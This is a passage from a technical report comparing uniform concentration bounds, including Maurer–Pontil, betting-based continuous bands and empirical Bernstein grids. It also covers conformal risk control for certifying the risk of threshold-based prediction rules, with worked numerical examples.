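With the same union bound, Hoeffding's inequality certified no requests at α = 0.05 and 73.8% at α = 0.10. At α = 0.15 it certified 99.8%, compared with 96.0% for empirical Bernstein. On a dataset with only 134 calibration points, at α = 0.20, Hoeffding's inequality certified 14.4% and empirical Bernstein 3.4%. With 100 thresholds, empirical Bernstein is also looser than DKW for the binary loss in the running example, with a margin of 0.047 compared with 0.039.

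### Maurer and Pontil's theorem for infinite families

A grid leaves gaps, and Maurer and Pontil proved a theorem that avoids them. It applies to infinite families of losses, provided that a limited number of members can approximate all the others on any sample. Let N be the number of members needed so that every loss in the family is within 1/n of one of them on each of 2n points, whichever points these are. Set M = 10N. For n ≥ 16, with probability at least 1 − δ, every member of the family satisfies

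risk ≤ empirical risk + √( 18s² ln(M/δ) / n ) + 15 ln(M/δ) / (n − 1).

The bound has the same form as on a grid, with M in place of 2m and larger constants. Each loss has its own sample variance s², so the theorem gives a computable certificate at every threshold.

Like the proof for binary losses, this one compares the calibration sample with a second, imaginary sample of n points and swaps pairs of points at random.

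1. The pointwise empirical Bernstein bound, applied to the second sample, holds for any given loss with probability at least 1/2. If the uniform bound fails for some loss on the real sample, then with probability at least 1/2 the two samples disagree about that loss by a large amount. The chance of a failure is therefore at most twice the chance of a large disagreement.

2. Fix the 2n points, so that only the swaps are random. Only the values of the losses on these points matter now, so the N approximating members can stand in for the whole family.

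3. For one member, a large disagreement requires at least one of five deviations in the means or standard deviations of the two samples. Each has probability at most e^(−x), where x is the number that appears in the theorem as ln(M/δ). A union bound over N members, with the factor 2 from the first step, gives 10N · e^(−x).

The constant 18 also comes from this comparison. The margin has to cover the fluctuation of the mean in each of the two samples and the empirical Bernstein margin in the second. Each of these three terms contributes √(2x) standard errors, for a total of 3√(2x) = √(18x). The variance term is therefore three times as wide as in the pointwise bound, even before counting the larger logarithm.

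### Covering an ordered family

Applying the theorem requires a value for N. Portier objects that having to approximate every loss at every point is restrictive, and for some families it is. But N is small for losses that all fall as one threshold rises, although this argument is not in either paper.

Take any 2n examples and divide the interval from 0 to 1 into steps of width 1/n. Record, for each example, the step that contains its loss. As t rises, each loss can only move to a lower step, and it can do so at most n times. With 2n examples there are at most 2n² moves in total, so the full list of 2n steps takes at most

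2n² + 1

different values. Two thresholds with the same list have losses within 1/n of each other on every example. Choosing one threshold for each list gives the required approximation, so N ≤ 2n² + 1.

The logarithm of this number is about 2 ln n, so the theorem gives a variance-aware uniform bound with an extra dependence on log n. A dependence of that order is unavoidable in the worst case, as the family with many nearly independent settings showed. For any monotone loss between 0 and 1, this 2009 theorem therefore gives, in terms of rates, the bound that Nguyen and colleagues asked for in 2024.

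The bound is useless as a certificate at ordinary sample sizes. With n = 1,000, M is about 20 million and ln(M/δ) is 19.8. The variance term is 0.030 and the last term is 0.297, so the margin is 0.327 and the certified level is 0.377. A better approximation of the family would not make the bound useful. Even if a single loss could approximate all the others, M would be 10 and the last term would still be 0.080.

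At a variance of 0.0025, this bound is wider than the constant-width bound of Nguyen and colleagues at every sample size, because by the time the last term is small, the growing logarithm has made the variance term too large. At a variance of 0.0001, this bound becomes narrower than theirs at about 140,000 calibration points.

The theorem remains useful in proofs where only the rate matters. For example, *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) uses Maurer and Pontil's theorem, with approximations at the same scale of 1/n, to get a bound that holds for a function the training algorithm selects from the same data.

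### Other uniform Bernstein inequalities

Later uniform inequalities improve parts of this result. The one in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) has a variance term with the constant 2, as in Bernstein's inequality for a single loss, and measures approximation by the average distance over the sample instead of the largest. For an ordered family, the average distance between the losses at two thresholds is the difference in their empirical risks, so about 1/ε thresholds are enough to approximate all the others within ε. The number needed is then of order n instead of n².

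However, the remaining terms have constants of 62 and 61. With the best choice of ε, the margin in the running example is about 0.42, even wider than Maurer and Pontil's. This bound becomes tighter than the constant-width one at about 275,000 points, but it contains the true variance, so a user would need an additional margin to replace the variance with an estimate.

*Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) proves an inequality whose leading term depends on each function's second moment, again with a log n overhead. For a loss with a large mean, the second moment can be much larger than the variance. But the inequality allows functions between −1 and 1, so we can apply it to the loss minus its risk, ℓ(t) − L(t). The second moment is then exactly the variance, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the error of the empirical risk. The shifted losses remain easy to approximate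 because L(t) is also monotone. This application isn't in the paper, but it confirms that a bound can depend on the true variance at every threshold, with an overhead of order log n.

Portier's bound for losses between 0 and 1 has much smaller constants, but its width depends on the mean loss rather than the variance. The proof expresses a loss as the probability that a uniform random number lies below it, much like the random thresholds of Nguyen and colleagues. In the running example, the best choice of the bound's free parameter gives a margin of 0.072.

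### Averaging wealth over thresholds

Clerico and colleagues replace the grid with a continuous average. They use betting at every threshold, so their band adapts to the variance and is anytime-valid. The upper bound below uses this report's notation, where losses fall as t rises from 0 to 1.

1. At every threshold t, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the losses at t against the true risk L(t). Neither side of the bet is favourable, so her expected wealth stays at 1. Nobody can play this game, because L(t) is unknown, but it serves the proof.

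2. She follows the Krichevsky–Trofimov strategy, a standard method from information theory. After n points, her wealth is at least 1/(2√n) times what the best constant bet would have earned. The user therefore never has to run the strategy. It is enough to compute the best constant bet in hindsight.

3. Average the wealth over all thresholds. The average also starts at 1 and has constant expectation, so by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/δ at all sample sizes with probability at least 1 − δ.

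4. Suppose it does, and consider a stretch of thresholds from t′ up to t. The average over the whole range is below 1/δ, so the average over this stretch is below 1/((t − t′)δ). At least one threshold in the stretch must have a wealth no higher than that.

5. Call that threshold r. The betting bound holds there, with a limit on the wealth that is larger than usual by a factor of 1/(t − t′). Since r ≤ t, the risk at t is at most the risk at r. Since t′ ≤ r, every calibration loss at t′ is at least as large as at r, so the upper bound computed at t′ is at least as large as the one at r. The bound computed at t′ is therefore valid at t.

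The paper does step 4 with a more general tool from PAC-Bayes theory, a set of methods for bounding averages over many predictors at once. The result is the same for a range of thresholds.

To state it, let G(t, R) be the logarithm of the wealth from the best constant bet against a candidate risk R:

G(t, R) = max over ν of Σ ln( 1 − ν(ℓᵢ(t) − R) ),

where ν can take any value that keeps the wealth from becoming negative. Let U(t, C) be the largest R with G(t, R) ≤ C. The paper's Proposition 1 then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all thresholds and all sample sizes simultaneously,

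L(t) ≤ the smallest value, over all t′ < t, of U( t′, ln( 2√n / ((t − t′)δ) ) ).

The same event also gives a lower bound, from thresholds above t.

A small gap t − t′ keeps the two risks close but makes the logarithm larger. The user may choose the best t′ for each t after seeing the data. If the loss is the share of labels missed, there are only finitely many candidates, because between two thresholds at which some calibration loss changes, U depends on t′ only through the gap, so the lowest t′ is best. With 1,000 photographs of five objects each, this leaves about 5,000 candidates.

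A grid is the special case where the average puts equal weight on m thresholds and none on the rest. Each of those m thresholds must then have a wealth below m/δ, which is the union bound. The paper therefore calls its own step a continuous union bound. The user can also put more of the weight where the risk is low by stretching the scale on which the gap is measured, as long as the scale doesn't depend on the calibration data.

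### The explicit form

To show how the band depends on the variance, the paper derives a simpler and wider version. For n ≥ 10,

L(t) ≤ empirical risk at t′ + √( 4CV(t′)/n ) + 8C/(3n), where C = ln( 2√n / ((t − t′)δ) )

and V(t′) is the sample variance of the loss at t′, with divisor n.

In the running example with a gap of 0.05, C is 10.1, of which 4.1 comes from the betting strategy, 3.0 from the gap and 3.0 from δ. The margin is 0.037, and the last term contributes 0.027 of it. The bound also adds the drop in empirical risk between t′ and t. If the risk falls evenly from 1 to 0, a gap of 0.05 adds another 0.05, so a smaller gap is better. The best gap is about 0.003, where the margin and the drop total 0.049, slightly worse than the constant-width bound.

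Most of this width comes from the simplification. For a loss that is 0 or 0.1 with equal probability, computing U directly gives a margin of 0.011 at a gap of 0.05, less than a third of the margin from the explicit form. If the risk falls evenly, the best gap is about 0.001 and the total is 0.016. These figures are not in the paper, which doesn't evaluate the band on general losses. They suggest that users should always compute the band directly and keep the explicit form for theory.

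Two formulas in the 2025 preprint need correcting. The sample variance is missing a square, so as printed it averages the deviations from the mean, which always gives 0. The relative-entropy version of the band uses the empirical risk at the target threshold, but the proof supports only using the empirical risk at the shifted thresholds on either side. Its upper limit also has the wrong gap inside the logarithm. The later formula for distribution functions, which the paper uses for its computations, has the shifted points in the right places.

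The relative-entropy version is equivalent to the full band for binary losses, but for other losses it still allows for the variance of a binary loss, as it does at a single threshold. Software written for distribution functions would therefore give a valid but unnecessarily wide bound for the share of labels missed.

### Simulations and the rate

Clerico and colleagues tested their band only on distribution functions, which correspond to binary losses. They drew samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points from one artificial distribution and compared their band, at δ = 0.05, with the two anytime-valid bands of Howard and Ramdas, one variance-adaptive and the other of constant width. Clerico and colleagues' band was consistently narrower than the variance-adaptive one. The constant-width band was much wider than theirs where the distribution function is near 0 or 1, but slightly narrower in the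 middle for the larger samples. Their band was particularly tight with 100 points. The comparison doesn't include bands for a fixed sample size, such as Berk–Jones, and nobody appears to have published a test with losses that take intermediate values.

The paper states that the band can't shrink faster than √(log n / n) where the variance is not zero, because the factor 2√n from the betting strategy puts a log n term in the margin. It suggests a different betting algorithm that would match the log log n of the law of the iterated logarithm.

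That change would remove only one of the two sources of log n. Where the risk falls steadily, the gap t − t′ must shrink at a rate of about 1/√n to keep the drop in risk small, so ln(1/(t − t′)) adds about half of ln n. The band therefore shrinks slightly more slowly than the best possible rate for binary losses, while for general bounded losses the log n is unavoidable in the worst case.

The other limit is that no theorem bounds the band's width in general, because the bound at t depends on the empirical risk at a different threshold. The paper gives a heuristic argument that the width is of order √(log n / n) for distribution functions without steep parts. The band covers the risk curve with probability 1 − δ whatever its width.

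### The three constructions side by side

The table assumes a variance of 0.0025 at the relevant thresholds and a risk that falls evenly from 1 to 0. The betting figures also assume a loss that takes two values 0.1 apart.

| Bound at n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 | Margin at t₁ or t′ | Total, with the drop in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Constant width (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Empirical Bernstein, 100 thresholds | 0.026 | 0.036 |
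| Empirical Bernstein, 400 thresholds | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Betting, 1,000 thresholds | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Maurer and Pontil's uniform theorem | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Clerico and colleagues, explicit form, gap 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| Clerico and colleagues, computed directly, gap 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The choice of inequality matters more than the way of covering the thresholds. With the drop in risk included, empirical Bernstein on an evenly spaced grid certifies 0.082 to 0.086, no better than the Berk–Jones band with randomly drawn thresholds, which certifies roughly 0.08 for this system without using its variance. Both betting methods do far better. The grid betting method is narrower than the continuous one because its bet sizes are tuned to n = 1,000, whereas the continuous band is also valid at every other sample size.

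The continuous band has an advantage when the risk curve drops suddenly. Suppose many labels share the same score, so that the risk falls from 0.30 to 0.05 at one threshold between two grid points. The grid's upper bound stays above 0.30 from there to the next grid point. The continuous band can use any t′ just above the drop. At a threshold one millionth of the range above the drop, its upper bound is about 0.07, because the penalty depends only on the logarithm of the gap. A user can't guard against such drops with a grid unless other data reveal where they are.

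### Data that are not independent

All three constructions, as stated, assume independent calibration points. The framework of Hultberg and colleagues does not require independence, and an appendix extends it from distribution functions to any bounded family of losses. For a general loss, the two-sided width of their band includes the average amount by which the loss on a new example varies across the interval containing the threshold. Smaller intervals reduce this amount, but each round of halving adds ln 2 to the logarithmic term. A fixed grid of 128 intervals takes seven rounds, which add 7 ln 2 = ln 128, the same amount that a union bound over 128 thresholds adds.

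The versions of the band for bounded losses depend either on the range or on the variance a binary loss would have, so they don't become tighter when a general loss varies less. The appendix also has a version for nonnegative quantities with no upper limit, which uses a bet in place of Hoeffding's inequality. Its margin depends on how far each value lies from a prediction made beforehand, much as in the newer empirical Bernstein bounds. Hultberg and colleagues use this version for weighted and censored data. It should also give a variance-aware upper bound for monotone losses under arbitrary dependence when applied to 1 minus the loss, but they don't work out or test this case.

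## Does a Bernstein bound help when the risk is controlled only on average?

All the certificates so far limit how often a calibration sample leads to a risk above α. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, only keeps the risk averaged over calibration samples at or below α. For monotone losses, this weaker guarantee needs no concentration inequality, so a variance-aware bound can improve almost nothing. Non-monotone losses again require a safety margin, and its size depends on the variance.

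### Monotone losses

The rule adds one imaginary loss of 1, the worst possible, to the n calibration losses. It selects the smallest threshold t̂ at which

(sum of the calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In the running example, an empirical risk of 0.05 gives 51/1,001, or 0.051. A user who fixed α = 0.051 in advance could therefore deploy this threshold, whatever the variance of the loss. Bernstein's inequality with a known variance gives upper bounds of 0.055 for the general bounded loss and 0.068 for the binary one.

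The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares t̂ with a threshold that nobody can compute.

1. Let t′ be the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples, including the next one, is at most α. The real loss on the next example is at most 1, so t̂ also meets this condition, and t′ ≤ t̂.
2. The loss is monotone, so the next example's loss at t̂ is at most its loss at t′.
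3. The threshold t′ depends on the n + 1 examples but not on their order. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the next example is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at t′ is then their average loss, which is at most α.

The proof doesn't use the variance. It assumes only that no example has a loss above α at the most cautious threshold, along with a technical continuity condition.

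The result is also nearly exact. If the examples are independent and the loss has zero probability of jumping at any fixed threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration points, the average risk is within 0.002 of α, so a sharper inequality could raise it by at most 0.002. In an experiment on MS-COCO with 4,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, where the loss was the share of true labels missed, the mean risk over 1,000 random splits was 0.0996.

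The variance still affects individual teams. In the running example, the risk at t̂ would typically differ from α by about 0.0016 for the general bounded loss and 0.0069 for the binary one. The risk would exceed α for roughly half of all teams, which the averaged guarantee allows.

### Recovering the last 1/n

A gap of order 1/n can be worth closing when there are few calibration points. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, close it for monotone losses with a method called recertification. The method uses e-values, which are non-negative statistics with an expected value of at most 1. When a rule controls the expected loss at α, its loss divided by α is an e-value. If that e-value's expected value is below 1, the rule's risk is below α, and a less cautious rule may also be valid.

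1. Add a candidate for the next example to the calibration sample. Hold out each of the n + 1 examples in turn, apply the rule to the other n, and record the loss on the one held out.
2. Add up these losses. A rule that ignores the order of the examples is valid for every exchangeable distribution exactly when the total never exceeds (n + 1)α. Divide whatever remains of (n + 1)α equally among the n + 1 examples.
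3. Do this for every possible candidate. Then lower the threshold as far as possible without raising any candidate's loss by more than its share.

The new rule is valid and never more cautious than the old one, so the user can repeat the procedure. Bai and Ramdas tested it on CIFAR-100, which contains small images in 100 classes, with 50 calibration points and α = 0.15. In the version where the prediction depends on the classifier's confidence, 500 rounds raised the mean risk from 0.142 to just under 0.150 and reduced the average prediction set from 10.8 labels to 8.9. The computing time per image rose from 0.003 to 138 milliseconds. With 1,000 calibration points, the mean risk can rise by at most 0.002, provided the conditions for the lower limit above hold.

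### Non-monotone losses on a grid

The second step of the proof fails for a non-monotone loss, such as the share of listed labels that are wrong, because the loss may be higher at t̂ than at t′. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to 1, however small α is.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, by Aldirawi, Li and Guo, limits the damage when the user chooses among m thresholds fixed in advance. The examples must be independent, and the risk at the last threshold must be at most α. The rule falls back on that threshold if none qualifies. The theorem states that

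E[L(t̂)] ≤ α + D(m, n), where D(m, n) = √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√(2n ln(2m)) ).

If the rule selects a threshold because it qualifies, the empirical risk there is at most α, so the true risk exceeds α by at most the largest error anywhere on the grid. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound limit the probability that this largest error exceeds any given size. Integrating this bound over all sizes shows that the expected largest error is at most D(m, n).

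The excess is of order √(log m / n), whereas monotone losses have no excess. With m = 100 thresholds and n = 10,000 calibration points, D is 0.0178. With 1,000 points it is 0.056, which is larger than α = 0.05. To bring the expected loss back to α, the user can run the rule at level α − D, but then the risk at the last threshold must also be at most α − D.

### What Bernstein's inequality saves

Here a variance-aware bound has a margin to reduce. The paper's refinement replaces D with

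σ_max · √( 2 ln(2m) / n ) + ln(2m) / (3n),

where σ_max is the largest standard deviation of the loss at any threshold on the grid. The user may take the smaller of the two corrections. The paper compares them for 200 thresholds.

| Calibration points | Hoeffding | Bernstein, σ_max = 0.1 | Bernstein, σ_max = 0.3 | Bernstein, σ_max = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
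| 5,000 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 20,000 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.012 |

At σ_max = 0.1, the correction shrinks by a factor of four to five. At σ_max = 0.5, the largest possible value, the small gain arises because the paper integrates Hoeffding's bound more crudely than Bernstein's, not because of the variance. The paper uses the standard inequality for an expected maximum only for Bernstein. Using it for Hoeffding too would lower the Hoeffding correction at n = 1,000 to 0.055, slightly below Bernstein's 0.057.

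The number of thresholds affects the Bernstein correction much less than the variance does. At n = 5,000 and σ_max = 0.3, going from 50 thresholds to 500 raises the correction only from 0.013 to 0.016.

### Why the noisiest threshold sets the width

The user subtracts a single correction from α before seeing the data. This correction must cover the expected largest error over the grid of thresholds, so one threshold with a high-variance loss increases the correction for every threshold. With a binary loss, one threshold with a risk near 1/2 is enough to cancel the gain from the Bernstein bound, even if the rule would never select that threshold.

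Much of this width is avoidable. With α = 0.05, the rule selects a threshold with a risk of 0.5 only if the empirical risk there is too low by 0.45. The following derivation, which is not in the paper, takes this into account. A threshold with a risk above α + x qualifies only if its empirical risk is at most α. The relative-entropy bound and a union bound therefore give

P( L(t̂) > α + x ) ≤ m · exp( −n · kl(α, α + x) ).

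Integrating this over x, with the probability capped at 1, gives an upper limit on the expected excess. For 100 thresholds and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.027 at n = 1,000 and 0.008 at n = 10,000, less than half of D in both cases. Computing it doesn't require knowing any variance. But, as always with the relative-entropy bound, the limit doesn't get smaller when a general bounded loss varies less than a binary one.

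### Paying for the failure event

Users seldom know σ_max, so the paper also gives an empirical Bernstein version. This is the grid bound described earlier for monotone losses, and it holds with probability 1 − δ. To illustrate its width, the paper uses the true standard deviation instead of an estimate. With 200 thresholds, σ_max = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.061 at n = 1,000 and 0.015 at n = 10,000, compared with Hoeffding corrections of 0.059 and 0.019.

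As the paper points out, Hoeffding's correction and the empirical Bernstein margin are not interchangeable. Hoeffding's correction bounds an expected value. The empirical Bernstein margin may be too small in 5% of samples, and in those samples the only limit on the risk is 1. Subtracting the margin from α therefore doesn't prove that the expected loss is at most α.

The simplest remedy is to set aside δ as well. If the risk is at most α − δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and at most 1 otherwise, the expected loss is at most α. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, accounts for failures in this way. For a grid of m thresholds whose last one always has a loss of 0, he shows that

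E[L(t̂)] ≤ α + ε + m · exp(−2nε²) for every ε ≥ 0.

The last term is the probability of failure. With 100 thresholds and 10,000 points, the best ε gives a total excess of 0.025, compared with 0.0178 for D. The bound is looser because it counts every failure as a full loss of 1, even when the error barely exceeds ε.

The same technique makes the empirical Bernstein bound usable, although neither paper carries out the calculation. The user checks at each threshold whether the empirical risk plus that threshold's own margin is at most α − δ, so the margin's width depends on the local variance. The fallback threshold must also have a risk of at most α − δ. With δ = 0.001, 100 thresholds and 10,000 points, the margin is 0.0053 at a threshold where the sample standard deviation is 0.05. The empirical risk there must therefore be at least 0.0063 below α, which is about a third of D.

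### A lower bound for this selection rule

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* also proves that the excess of conformal risk control can reach order √(log m / n). The example uses binary losses that are independent across thresholds. The last threshold has risk exactly α, and all the others have risk α + g, where g is a small multiple of √(ln m / n).

Each of the m − 1 unsafe thresholds has a probability of at least 1/(16√m) of qualifying by luck. With at least four thresholds on the grid, the chance that one or more of the unsafe ones qualify is then at least 9%. The expected excess is g times this chance, so for large enough n,

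E[L(t̂)] ≥ α + c · min( 1, √(ln m / n) ),

where the constant c depends only on α.

The upper and lower bounds have the same rate but differ greatly in size. For α = 0.05, 100 thresholds and 10,000 points, the lower bound on the excess is only about 0.0002, while the upper bound is 0.0178. Under a normal approximation, the worst choice of g in this example gives an excess of about 0.004.

A loss with lower variance could still have a smaller excess, because the lower bound uses binary losses and its proof keeps g below a multiple of their standard deviation, √(α(1 − α)). The bound also applies only to the rule that takes the smallest qualifying threshold. In the example, a user who always took the last threshold would have no excess, because the risk there is exactly α.

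### Rules that hardly depend on any one example

On real data, neighbouring thresholds usually have similar errors, so adding or removing one example may hardly change the selected threshold. Angelopoulos bases a guarantee on this stability.

Given n + 1 examples, we leave out each in turn, use the rule to choose a threshold from the other n, and average the losses on the examples left out. A reference rule chooses a single threshold from all n + 1 examples. The original rule is β-stable if its left-out average exceeds the average loss at the reference threshold by at most β in expectation. If the reference rule has an expected loss of at most α − β, the original rule's is at most α. For monotone losses, conformal risk control is stable with β = 0, which recovers its original guarantee.

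Some non-monotone losses come close to this. Suppose each loss changes by at most K per unit of t, and the empirical risk crosses α with a slope of at least s and stays away from α at less cautious thresholds. Then β is K/(s(n + 1)), which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. In selective prediction, removing one example can shift the threshold by some number of places in the confidence ranking, and β is at most 2 · max(α, 1 − α)/(n + 1) times the expected value of that number. The expected shift is small if the classifier's confidence ranks its answers well.

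Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data. The estimate was 0.006 for selective prediction on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration points, and 0.00007 for the share of falsely marked pixels in tumour images with 500 points. A grid of 100 thresholds would require a correction D of 0.056 with 1,000 points and 0.080 with 500. Bernstein's correction, with σ_max = 0.1, would be 0.012 and 0.018, still larger than the estimates of β.

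An object-detection experiment in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* shows how much the larger correction can lengthen detection lists. The loss combined missed objects with a penalty for long lists, and the target was α = 0.33, with 2,500 calibration images and 200 thresholds. The uncorrected rule already had a mean risk close to the target, with 5.1 detections per image. Subtracting D lowered the mean risk to about 0.31 and raised the number of detections to 8.7 per image. It also reduced the share of random splits with a test risk above α from 48% to 1%, but the averaged guarantee doesn't limit that share. The adjusted level was about 0.29, but the last threshold had an empirical risk of about 0.32, so the condition for the exact guarantee probably failed.

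The stability estimates are small enough that allowing for them changes little, but they are not guaranteed bounds. Angelopoulos leaves to future work a proof that the resampled β is large enough.
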